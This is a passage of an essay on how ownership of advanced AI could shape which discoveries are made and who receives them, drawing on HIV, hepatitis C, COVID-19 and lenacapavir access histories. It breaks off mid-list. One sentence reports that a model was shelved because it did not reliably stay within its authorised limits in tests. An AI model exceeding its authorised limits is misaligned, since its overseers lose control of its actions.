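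Developers' revenue can rise without their share of the value rising. If the price of a task falls to a tenth and customers buy fifty times as many, revenue grows fivefold while customers keep more of the value of each task. Much of that revenue also goes to the suppliers of chips and data centres. On balance, the evidence suggests that competition still limits how much developers keep. A developer with a lead of a few months can charge a lot, but not for long, and it has to keep spending heavily to stay ahead.

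### If one firm's AI pulled away

A four-month lag is harmless only while AI improves slowly. Suppose the amount of research AI can do in a day doubles every year. A rival four months behind can then do about 79 percent as much as the leader, and most customers could make do with the rival's AI. If the leader's AI began to improve itself and doubled its output every month, a rival four months behind could do only a sixteenth as much. If the rival also improved more slowly, it would fall further behind every month.

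The small lag of open models would then stop protecting customers. Prices might keep falling, though by less, because rivals would still reach old levels of ability eventually, and because even a monopolist lowers his price when his costs fall. But he passes on only part of the saving. Suppose the cost of supplying the watering formula to each farm fell from $40 to zero. Competing suppliers would cut their price from $40 to zero, while a single owner would cut his only from $70 to $50. So cheaper AI wouldn't by itself show that customers still had a choice.

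The leader might also stop selling access to its best AI and use it to make its own discoveries. Rivals could then no longer catch up by training their models on that AI's answers. They could still hire the leader's researchers, but that wouldn't help much if the AI had done the research.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson gives a reason to doubt that a lead would last. Extra computing power improves an AI less and less, so he expects cheap models to improve as fast as the most advanced ones within a few years, and then faster. This argument is strong if the leader is simply richer, but weaker if the leader's AI keeps finding better methods that stay secret, especially as better software has recently lowered prices more than cheaper chips have. Leading developers already use AI in their own research, and open models have stayed within several months of them, so nobody seems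 to have pulled away yet. That is reassuring about AI that helps researchers, but it is weak evidence about AI that could replace them.

Even if nobody could copy the AI, rivals could copy many of its discoveries. A farmer can learn the watering formula without knowing how the AI found it, and patents would still expire if courts could enforce the law against the owner. The profits from each discovery would then fade much as they did in Nordhaus's data, but the owner would always have new discoveries to sell. If the discoveries were worth $50 trillion a year to the world and the owner kept only 2.2 percent, he would make $1.1 trillion a year in extra profit, whereas thousands of firms shared the innovators' 2.2 percent in the postwar United States.

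## Which problems the owners would work on and what they would publish

A company earns nothing from a discovery that nobody can pay for, however many lives it would save. Suppose 10 million people have worn-out knees, another 10 million have a deadly parasite, and the two conditions are equally hard to cure. Insurers would pay $5,000 for each knee patient, while the people with the parasite could pay $5 each. The knee treatment could bring in $50 billion and the parasite drug $50 million, so a profit-seeking owner would start with knees. The parasite drug might spread as quickly as optimists expect discoveries to, but only after somebody had chosen to develop it.

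### How the size of a market steers research

The drug industry's record looks a lot like this example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than 1,000 new chemical compounds as medicines since 2008, but only 13 targeted malaria, tuberculosis or neglected diseases, according to Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026). Neglected diseases, such as river blindness and leprosy, mainly affect people too poor to pay for treatment. The count doesn't prove that money is the reason, because drugs for these diseases might also be harder to find.

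The best-known test of whether money influences what gets researched is Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). A good drug creates its own market, so high sales can result from research as well as encourage it. Acemoglu and Linn therefore used a change that drug companies hadn't caused, the ageing of America's baby boomers. They took survey data on how much people of each age spent on 33 categories of drug, held those spending habits fixed, and calculated how much each market would have grown or shrunk between 1970 and 2000 solely because each age group's income changed.

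For example, suppose people under 30 spend 0.1 percent of their income on one type of drug, everyone else spends 0.3 percent, and each group earns $1 trillion in total. The potential market is $4 billion. If the younger group's income falls to $0.8 trillion and the older group's rises to $1.5 trillion, the potential market grows to $5.3 billion, even though each group still spends the same share of its income on the drug and no new drug has appeared.

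Acemoglu and Linn then compared these potential markets with FDA approvals. When a potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent. They found that actual spending also rose by about 4 percent, which makes this large response more plausible, since the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to spending. The result generally held up when they allowed for scientific advances such as biotechnology, though they note that the extra drugs may have been less useful than the average one.

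Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. In their preferred estimate, a market that is 1 percent larger attracts only about 0.25 percent more new drugs. At that rate, doubling a market would increase the number of new drugs by about 19 percent, whereas proportional growth would double it. Money evidently attracts research, but how strongly is much less certain. If the effect is weak, anyone trying to redirect research by paying for it would have to spend a great deal on each extra drug.

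Governments and charities pay for some of the research that companies neglect. They and other funders spent $4.17 billion on research into neglected diseases in 2023, nearly $650 million less than in the peak year of 2018, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). At that rate, they would take 29 years to spend the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Google. Tuberculosis research received $806 million, although governments had agreed on a target of $5 billion a year, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). These figures predate 2025, when the American government withdrew nearly all its support for this kind of global health work, according to Devpolicy Blog.

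Even modest sums can achieve a good deal. Medicines Development for Global Health, a non-profit company in Australia, developed the drug moxidectin for river blindness. The World Health Organization reports that the number of people who needed treatment or other help for neglected tropical diseases fell by 36 percent between 2010 and 2024, to 1.41 billion (allAfrica, *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action*, 2026). Much of that progress came from getting existing medicines to people, so it is weaker evidence of what research can achieve.

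### If AI made research a hundred times cheaper

Optimists can reply that small markets would matter less if research cost very little. Suppose the parasite drug would cost $1 billion to develop and bring in $50 million after manufacturing costs. No company would develop it. If AI cut the development cost to $10 million, the drug would make a profit of $40 million, and even a purely selfish owner would want to develop it.

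Acemoglu and Linn's theoretical model supports this reply. In it, companies' yearly research spending on a disease is π − r/δ, or zero if that is negative. Here π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, r is the interest rate, and δ is the average number of discoveries per dollar of research. One discovery therefore costs 1/δ dollars on average, and r/δ is a year's interest on that cost.

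1. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a yearly profit of $2.5 million is worth $50 million in total, the same as the parasite drug.
2. If a discovery costs $1 billion, a year's interest on it is $50 million. That is far more than $2.5 million, so companies do no research on the parasite.
3. If a discovery costs $10 million, a year's interest is $0.5 million. Companies then spend $2 million a year and find a new or better drug about every five years.

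However, companies in this model can always buy more research at the same price, so work on one disease never delays work on another. Real owners would have limited computing power and laboratory space. If an owner could handle 100 projects a year and 250 other projects would earn $500 million each, the parasite drug would have to wait until the third year, although it would earn five times what it costs. If another 100 such projects turned up every year, the owner would never develop the drug. Cheaper research could even lengthen the queue by making many more projects worth doing.

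A superintelligence might help to build more chips and laboratories, which would shorten the queue again, but clinical trials also need patients, doctors and time. Devpolicy Blog puts the cost of bringing one medicine to market at more than $1 billion over 10 to 15 years. If $400 million of that went on trials, they would still cost eight times the parasite drug's expected revenue, even if an AI did everything else for nothing. The trials would have to become far cheaper too, which might happen if Amodei is right that better drugs need smaller trials.

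The optimists' reply is more convincing if people other than the owner can use the AI. A charity doesn't need the parasite drug to make money. The $4.17 billion that funders spent in 2023 would pay for about four projects at $1 billion each, or 417 at $10 million each. Universities have already used automated research in this way. Eve, a robot system, combined automated tests of chemical compounds with machine learning, and in 2015 its developers reported using it to look for drugs against tropical diseases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. If the owner refused to rent out the AI, or rented it only to the highest bidder, charities would have to find another way to influence what it worked on.

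### Paying for a vaccine in advance

An outside buyer can make it profitable to develop a treatment for a neglected disease by promising in advance to pay for it. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a future vaccine if it meets certain standards and the manufacturer agrees to keep the price to poor countries low. If nobody produces the vaccine, the donors pay nothing. The best-known example was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

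Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the terms, which they describe in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, an international body that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. The countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company received a share of the fund equal to the share of those doses it promised to supply. In the first round, Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent, which entitled each to $225 million on top of the price, paid as a subsidy on the early doses.

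The designers had a good reason to link the money to promised capacity. If the fund had paid a bonus on every dose regardless of capacity, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole $1.5 billion.

By 2018, nearly half of the target children in these countries had received the pneumococcal vaccine, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues cite estimates that it had reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. Nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, but they compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi also bought the rotavirus vaccine for poor countries, but without such a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in these countries caught up with global coverage almost five years sooner. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus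 vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it.

The comparison is useful, but the vaccines differed in other ways. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also finds unusually fast uptake, but mentions other programmes that helped and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. It concludes that nobody can attribute the results to the commitment alone.

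The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objects to the cost and the choice of disease. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that manufacturers were already developing others, so there was little research left to speed up. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund, while the Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to qualify, received 5 percent. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF thinks the negotiators who set the $3.50 price knew too little about what the vaccine cost to make.

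Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be judged against the lowest the companies would have accepted, which could be well above the cost of production. If the donors offer too little and the companies refuse, children die, which is worse than wasting some money by offering too much. On one set of assumptions, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the $2 offer had only a 4 percent risk of refusal, though that figure depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the savings. But both companies later carried on at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have taken part for less than $3.50. So $3.50 may have been a sensible offer at the time, even though it probably paid at least one company more than it needed.

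MSF's point about research matters more for a superintelligence than the dispute over price. The commitment shows that a buyer can get companies to build factories for poor customers, but it is weak evidence that a buyer can get them to look for something new. Acemoglu and Linn cite better evidence from the economist Amy Finkelstein, who studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. Companies started significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases.

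An owner with a long queue of profitable projects would be expensive to redirect. In the earlier example, the parasite drug would bring in $50 million and displace a project worth $500 million. A donor would have to add at least $450 million to change the owner's mind, even though the work would cost only $10 million. If several companies had similar AI and spare capacity, they would compete for the contract and the price would fall towards $10 million. With only one owner, donors might also not know whether the AI would need a year or an afternoon to design the drug, so they would negotiate from an even weaker position than the buyers of the pneumococcal vaccine.

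### What AI developers have given away

An owner who makes a discovery also has to decide whether to publish it. Google DeepMind has been both very generous and fairly restrictive with the same line of research. Its AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding that shape used to require long, expensive experiments. DeepMind published the code in 2021, and a free database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, according to King. A researcher studying an obscure parasite can look up its proteins there without asking permission.

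AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024. It also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including the small molecules that make up many drugs, so it is much more useful for designing medicines. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The companies described the system in *Nature* but at first kept the code private and offered a website for non-commercial use, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of molecules. DeepMind released the code six months later, after scientists complained, but it gave the trained parameters only to academics who applied for them and still didn't allow commercial use.

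Isomorphic Labs uses such methods to design its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune diseases, and to design drugs for the pharmaceutical companies Eli Lilly and Novartis. Cancer kills people everywhere, so there is good reason to work on it, but drugs for cancer and immune diseases also have many customers in rich countries.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can read and build on all the manuscripts, but they can't ask the model questions of their own.

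| | What outsiders can use | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | the code and more than 200 million predicted structures | little |
| AlphaFold 3 | the code, and for approved academics the trained model | the right to use its model commercially |
| Isomorphic Labs' drug design | mainly the finished drugs, if any reach the market | its methods and drug candidates |
| OpenAI's mathematics | 722 manuscripts | the model that wrote them, and the choice of problems |

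In these cases, the developers released more when the work was further from something they could sell. OpenAI loses little by publishing a theorem, which nobody can patent and which brings good publicity, whereas Isomorphic Labs would lose a lot by giving away a promising cancer drug. The mathematical release is therefore weak evidence of what an owner would do with medical discoveries.

Keeping AlphaFold 3 restricted worked only for a while. In November 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similar system that anyone could use, even for profit, and reported that it was about as accurate. But they could work from AlphaFold 3's published description, and an owner who published nothing would be harder to imitate.

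Some discoveries are hard to hide. A company has to describe an invention to patent it, and has to show regulators its trial results to sell a drug. But it could use a better way to make batteries or train AI without telling anyone. It might also keep quiet about its failures, which would leave other researchers to repeat them. An owner who wanted to stay ahead would have the most reason to hide discoveries that helped the AI improve itself.

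### Who may use the strongest models

Developers also restrict access to some of their strongest models because they think the models could be dangerous. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

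Restrictions in biology would affect medical research more directly. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm, though the company judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Someone designing a vaccine could ask the same question about how a virus evades the immune system as someone designing a weapon, so a model that refuses to answer it stops the vaccine researcher too.

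A company could instead check who its users are and give trusted scientists more access. This seems better than refusing everyone, but it would let the company decide whom to trust. A famous laboratory in Boston would probably get through the checks faster than a small one in Kampala, even though the small one might be closer to the patients. King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power, and these checks could contribute to that even if the company had no bad intentions.

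A safety restriction can also be good for business. If a company lets no one else use its best model for drug research, it avoids some real risks as well as competition. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more to the company. They would have more reason to trust the restriction if an independent body could examine the evidence and hear appeals from researchers the company had turned away.

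Altman and Pachocki write that deciding what is worth doing will be a key long-term role for people. They expect that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. But when a model stays private, the company's own staff decide what it works on, however much of the work they later publish.

### What the owners have promised for disease research

Owners can also pay for unprofitable research. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that the OpenAI Foundation would commit $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to protecting society from AI's risks. The announcement gave no timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these and other causes. Its early medical priorities included Alzheimer's disease, which companies already work on because many patients live in rich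 countries.

If the whole $25 billion went to neglected diseases, it would pay for about six years of research at the 2023 rate. The Foundation gave away roughly $41 million in 2025. It had announced $40.5 million that year for American community organisations, so disease research probably got little or nothing. One early year isn't strong evidence that the Foundation will break its promise. Its spending on disease research in 2026 and 2027 will be a much better test.

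Anthropic's founders have pledged about $112 billion to charity. That could pay for 27 years of neglected-disease research at the 2023 level of spending, if they chose to spend it that way and their shares kept their value.

Research on diseases of the poor already depends heavily on a few rich donors. The Gates Foundation provided 83 percent of the world's philanthropic money for neglected-disease research in 2023, according to Impact Global Health. Many people are alive because of such giving, which supports the optimists' view that one generous owner can do a lot of good. But the donor also chooses which diseases get attention, and researchers have few other sources of funding if the donor loses interest.

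Owners could also donate research time, which might be worth more than money if computing power and laboratories were scarce. Suppose the owner with room for 100 projects a year let a public health agency choose one of them. If the agency chose the parasite drug, the owner would earn $50 million from that project instead of $500 million, and its total revenue would fall by less than 1 percent, from $50 billion to $49.55 billion. A law could require every developer to do the same.

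## How discoveries reach the people who need them

After an owner agrees to develop the parasite drug, somebody still has to make it, pay for it and get it to patients. The best evidence of how long this takes when a private company owns the discovery comes from medicine, because the benefits are large and researchers have estimated how many people got the drugs and how many died without them.

### HIV drugs

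By late 1996, doctors in rich countries could keep people with HIV alive with a combination of three drugs. Around 2000, only about one in a thousand Africans with HIV was getting treatment, according to 't Hoen, Berger and colleagues (2011), in *Driving a decade of change*. The companies that held the patents were then almost the only sellers. The price fell quickly once others began selling generics, which are copies with the same active ingredients:

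| When | Seller | Price of a year's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | patent owners | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| Early 2001 | patent owners, at their lowest announced discount for poor countries | about $1,000 |
| Early 2001 | Cipla, an Indian generic manufacturer | $350 |
| By 2010 | the cheapest generic manufacturers | $67 |

Cipla could sell copies because India didn't yet grant patents on medicines themselves. The 1994 trade agreement TRIPS required World Trade Organization members to offer 20-year patents in every field of technology, but India had until 2005 to apply this to medicines. Indian companies also put three drugs into a single pill, which made treatment much simpler. In rich countries, three different companies held the patents on those drugs.

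Patients elsewhere could benefit only if their own governments let the copies in. After South Africa passed a law to make medicines cheaper, about 40 drug companies sued its government in 1998. They dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world. That November, members of the World Trade Organization declared that countries could interpret the patent rules in ways that protect public health.

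The declaration made it safer for governments to issue compulsory licences, which let someone other than the patent's owner make a product for a reasonable payment. 't Hoen and colleagues count 17 low- and middle-income countries that issued such licences, or similar ones for government use, to get generic HIV drugs. More than 60 used some exception in the patent rules. Some companies also licensed their drugs voluntarily under threat of a compulsory licence.

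The owners of HIV drugs had been offering poor countries discounts since 2000. But *A win-win solution?* cites a review of more than 7,000 purchases between 2002 and 2007, in which the owners' discounted prices for 15 of 18 drugs were 23 to 498 percent higher than generic prices.

Even at $350 a year, HIV drugs cost more than most African patients could pay. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that, in the early 2000s, about 300,000 of the 6 million people who could have benefited immediately were getting the drugs. The number rose quickly after governments created the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the United States started its own AIDS programme. By about 2010, more than 5 million people in developing countries were on treatment. By the end of 2025, 32.1 million people worldwide were being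 treated and another 8.9 million were not, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Science Has Done Its Part'* (2026).

Many people with HIV died before antiretroviral drugs reached them. South Africa alone had an estimated 370,000 AIDS deaths in 2003, according to *HAART* (2005). A model in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* suggests that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths there between 2000 and 2014, and would have prevented 2.20 million, about 480,000 more, if the country had moved quickly.

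Patents can't take all the blame for those deaths. President Thabo Mbeki's government resisted the scientific evidence on AIDS and was slow to provide the drugs even after Cipla's offer. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate that the government's delay cost more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005. (Many of these people are probably also among the 480,000.)

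Price was a bigger obstacle in the late 1990s, but even then it wasn't the only one. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) describes how United Nations agencies, academics and donors argued for spending on prevention instead, because treatment seemed too expensive and too complicated for poor countries. These groups might have given different advice if the drugs had already cost $350.

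### Hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver. Sofosbuvir, which transformed its treatment, went on sale in the United States in 2013 at $84,000 for a 12-week course, or $1,000 a day, according to the medical review *Hepatitis C*.

The American company Gilead acquired sofosbuvir, rather than discovering it, when it bought the drug's owner for $11 billion in 2011. The final trials were nearly complete by then. Gilead sold more than $20 billion of sofosbuvir between 2014 and 2017, according to *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe*, and the drug's main European patent runs until 2028.

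The drug itself is cheap to make. *Minimum prices of generic hepatitis C direct acting antivirals fall below US$50* (Hill, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a manufacturer could profitably sell a full curative course for less than $50. That figure includes the price of active ingredients exported from India, the cost of making and packing the tablets, and a 26 percent profit margin. Even in January 2015, when the active ingredient in sofosbuvir still cost $10,100 a kilogram, the roughly 34 grams each patient needed cost about $340.

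In 2014 Gilead licensed Indian manufacturers to sell generic versions of its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in dozens of poorer countries, without the years of protest that came before affordable HIV drugs. The licences left out several large middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, which had to negotiate their own prices.

Cheap generics still didn't reach most patients quickly. Hill and colleagues report that 1.6 million people worldwide were cured with the new drugs in 2016, while 1.5 million became infected. They estimate that eliminating the disease by 2030 would take at least 5 million cures a year. This is difficult partly because people can carry the virus for years without symptoms, so health services have to find and test people who feel well.

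The price has fallen much less in the United States. The medical review lists a generic combination of sofosbuvir and a newer drug at $24,000, nearly 500 times the price that Hill and colleagues considered feasible. A Gilead subsidiary sells that generic, so it isn't the kind of competition that Cipla provided.

The owner's best defence is that high prices pay for research. Investors might not have funded sofosbuvir without the hope of a large profit, so one can't assume that patients could have had the same drug for $50 in 2013. The defence would be weaker for an owner whose AI could find a drug for a few million dollars.

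### COVID-19 vaccines

The first person outside a clinical trial received a COVID-19 vaccine on 8 December 2020. A year later, about 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income countries (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

An international scheme called COVAX was supposed to prevent this gap. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had shipped only 311 million by October, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters*. The total was just over 1 billion by late January 2022, according to Yoo, Mehta and colleagues (2022) in *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*. Watson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to some countries taking a large share of the world's supply, manufacturers breaking their contracts with COVAX, some doses arriving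 close to their expiry dates, and many people not wanting the vaccine.

Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in that first year, but only about 180,000 of them in low-income countries. If every low-income country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 percent of people, the vaccines would have prevented about 81,000 more deaths there, an increase of 45 percent. Reaching the WHO's target of 40 percent instead would have raised the number prevented by about 200,000.

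*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* gives a higher estimate for 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries. If they had vaccinated people as fast as selected rich countries did, they would have avoided more than half of their COVID-19 deaths. This assumes that manufacturers could have made enough doses and that health workers could have given them that quickly. In a more modest scenario, each country gets the same number of doses as it really did, but as early as the rich countries got theirs. That would have prevented 6 to 50 percent of deaths, depending on the country, though people elsewhere would have waited longer.

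The main problem in 2021 was a shortage of vaccine doses, and governments that could pay early got them first. Permission to copy the vaccines would have helped less than it did with HIV drugs, because a vaccine manufacturer needs specialised factories and detailed knowledge of the production process as well as a formula.

Those governments had selfish reasons to share. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* calculates that each dollar rich countries spent on vaccinating poorer ones saved the rich countries' own economies $28. The exact figure depends on a simplified model, but it suggests that even people who would gain from sharing may put themselves first in an emergency. This weakens the argument that owners will share simply because they would lose little by it.

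### Lenacapavir

The newest case, the HIV drug lenacapavir, is going better. Each injection protects people from HIV for six months, and the drug nearly eliminated new infections in two studies of people at high risk. Gilead's list price in the United States is $28,218 a year, while generic versions will cost about $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to *Approval of a Cheap Version of HIV-prevention Shot Lenacapavir Raises Hopes* (Ungar, 2026). The pills that people take with their first injection bring the cost of starting to about $55.

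Gilead licensed six manufacturers to make royalty-free generics of its HIV prevention drug eight months before regulators approved its own version, according to WSOC-TV's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026). American regulators tentatively approved the first generic in November 2026, and a shipment reached Zambia on 25 November. Poorer countries usually wait five to ten years for the generic version of a new medicine, but this one took about a year, according to Bhekisisa's *A Historic Year for HIV Prevention. A Dangerous Year for HIV Funding*.

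Gilead gave up few sales by doing this, because hardly anyone in those countries could have paid the American price. The earlier fights over HIV drugs had also shown what might happen to a company that refused.

The licences exclude many countries with high rates of HIV and restrict which companies may make the drug, according to Health-e News' *Twice-Yearly HIV Prevention Shot Priced At $40* (2025). Brazil was left out, although Brazilians had taken part in one of the two main trials, and it is one of 21 countries where infections are rising, according to Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026). South Africa is allowed to buy the generics, but in December 2025 the Mail & Guardian reported that none of the companies in the country's plan to make the injection at home had a licence from Gilead.

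By the end of November 2026, about 189,000 people had received a first dose, just over half of them in South Africa. That is less than 1 percent of the 20 million who need this kind of protection. International funders aim to reach 3 million people by 2028, according to *Global HIV Response Falters as Funding Cuts Raise Fears of Resurgence* (Olugbode, 2026).

Some of the remaining delays are small and practical. South Africa's regulator doesn't expect to register a generic injection until early 2027. Generic versions of the starting pills aren't available yet either, so every new patient still depends on Gilead for a few tablets.

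Money is a larger obstacle. A year's injections for all 20 million people would cost $800 million at $40 per person, not counting nurses and HIV tests. International funding for HIV fell by nearly twice that amount, $1.5 billion, in 2025. IBTimes UK reports that about 446,000 fewer people received the older, daily prevention pills that year in the countries that published figures.

### What would still work against the owner of a superintelligence

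In the HIV and hepatitis C cases, patent owners' prices kept many patients waiting for drugs that cost little to make. Rival manufacturers, changes in the law, public money and protest shortened the wait. All four might work less well against the owner of a superintelligence.

Rivals could probably still copy a pill designed by an AI, but a treatment that the AI adjusted daily for each patient would be much harder to copy. Copying also requires factories that the AI's owner doesn't control. In 2008, 96 of the 100 countries covered by *A lifeline to treatment* reported buying HIV drugs from Indian generic manufacturers. If one company had bought those manufacturers, or if India had granted patents on medicines ten years earlier, most of the poor world would have had few other suppliers.

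A compulsory licence works only if the government dares to issue one. In 2001, a drug company that lost a patent dispute could withhold only a few products from the country. The owner of a superintelligence might control most new medicines and the software that runs a country's hospitals, so a government that overrode one patent could lose access to all the owner's other patented products. Governments would be safer acting together, as they did at the World Trade Organization. They could also ask for licences before a dispute arises, since Gilead signed licences before its drug was approved.

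Public funding should continue to help discoveries reach the people who need them as long as governments have money to spend and the owner wants it. It helps the poor least when supply is short, because richer buyers can outbid them, as they did for vaccines.

Protest worked partly because some of the protesters were insiders. Yale University held the patent on stavudine, an HIV drug its researchers had developed. A generic version cost one thirty-fourth of the brand-name price in South Africa, but the patent blocked its sale there. In 2001, researchers and students pressed Yale to act, and it renegotiated its agreement with the company that sold the drug so that developing countries could get the generic. An AI company that needed hardly any human scientists would have fewer insiders to put pressure on it.

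So people should probably rely most on being able to copy individual discoveries, and should protect the independent factories and courts that make copying possible. Whether protest and public money work depends more on what the owner wants.

### What cheap research doesn't remove

Some delays would remain even if the owner gave every discovery away. In Daily Maverick's *What if the doomers are wrong and AI solves everything?* (2026), the South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley imagines that AI has cured cancer by 2035, but points out that it still can't make the drug appear in a clinic in Soweto. Somebody has to test the drug, manufacture it, deliver it and employ a nurse to give it.

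New drugs must be tested before they reach patients, and about 90 percent of those that enter human trials fail, according to Boykey Sidley (2026) in *There is a nobler side to the AI hype*. A drug that works in one population may need a different dose in another. The University of Cape Town has won $1.6 million from Google's charitable arm to map genetic variants that affect how African patients process medicines, according to allAfrica's *Google Grant Boosts UCT's Ai-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026).

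The cost of trials also complicates the case against patents. In *F Cancer*, the AI critic Gary Marcus repeats the physician Emilia Javorsky's example of the drug tanespimycin. It was difficult to produce and its patent had little time left, so further investment was hard to justify. If AI makes discovery cheap but trials stay expensive, weakening patents could leave good drugs untested unless the public pays for the trials.

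A shortage of staff was the next obstacle to HIV treatment. Ford and colleagues report that Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, and that more than half of Mozambique's doctors worked in the capital. Several African countries responded by training nurses to manage routine treatment, and randomised trials later confirmed that this worked. Health officials had to reorganise their clinics and keep paying the nurses, but they didn't need a new drug.

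These limits partly depend on ownership, because a high drug price can be one reason a country has no clinics ready. If drugs cost $10,000 per person, a health ministry with $1 million can treat 100 people. If they cost $100, it can treat 5,000 people and still have $500,000 for nurses and clinics. Donors also became much more willing to pay for HIV treatment once the drugs were cheap.

Sidley cites the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but that far fewer people there use them. Sidley expects AI to follow the same pattern. He thinks a woman in Soweto with a cheap phone will get better medical triage than a patient in an expensive London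 practice had ten years ago, but that rich people will get far more.

He also explains why it isn't enough for prices to fall eventually. Suppose a treatment that extends life costs $500,000 in 2032 and $5,000 ten years later. People who can afford only the lower price have to wait until 2042, and the price drop doesn't help those who die before then.

A superintelligence might be able to run the trials, build the factories and send robots to do the nursing, which could shorten the delays a great deal. But if the same few people owned the robots, they would control the delivery of medicine as well as its discovery, so ownership would matter more than it does now.

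Clean energy only partly follows the pattern. Many manufacturers compete to sell solar panels, so no single owner has been able to keep them expensive, and their price fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s. The main obstacles in poor countries are often weak electricity grids and expensive loans. A $1,000 loan for panels, repaid over 25 years, costs about $57 a year at 3 percent interest and $155 a year at 15 percent. A fusion reactor that only one company knew how to build would be more like a COVID-19 vaccine, because other countries would need that company's knowledge as well as its permission.

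## Whether people keep income and influence when their work is not needed

Somebody has to pay for even a $40 injection, and most of the money now comes from wages, either directly or through taxes on them. Work also gives people some influence, because a government that depends on their taxes can't ignore them completely. If AI and robots could do every job, people could lose their income, their influence or both. Keeping an income doesn't guarantee keeping any influence. For example, a citizen of Qatar can live comfortably on the state's gas revenue with almost no say in how the country is run.

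### Why more machines have meant higher wages

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so wealth tends to become ever more concentrated until a war or a reckless heir interrupts the process. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that his account will probably hold in the future, although it was wrong about the past.

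Capital here means everything productive besides labour, such as hammers, factories and software. A carpenter gets a lot of use from a first hammer, less from a second and hardly any from a tenth. As owners accumulate capital, each unit therefore earns less, while the workers who can use it become scarcer relative to capital and better paid. This has tended to correct the growing concentration of wealth that Piketty feared. But if robots could swing the hammers, owners could keep adding both, and workers would no longer become scarce.

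The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital replaces labour. It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. Suppose capital earns $0.50 for every $1 that labour earns, so capital receives a third of income. Capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, and nothing else changes.

1. What one unit of capital earns, relative to the wage, falls by a factor of 100^(1/σ).
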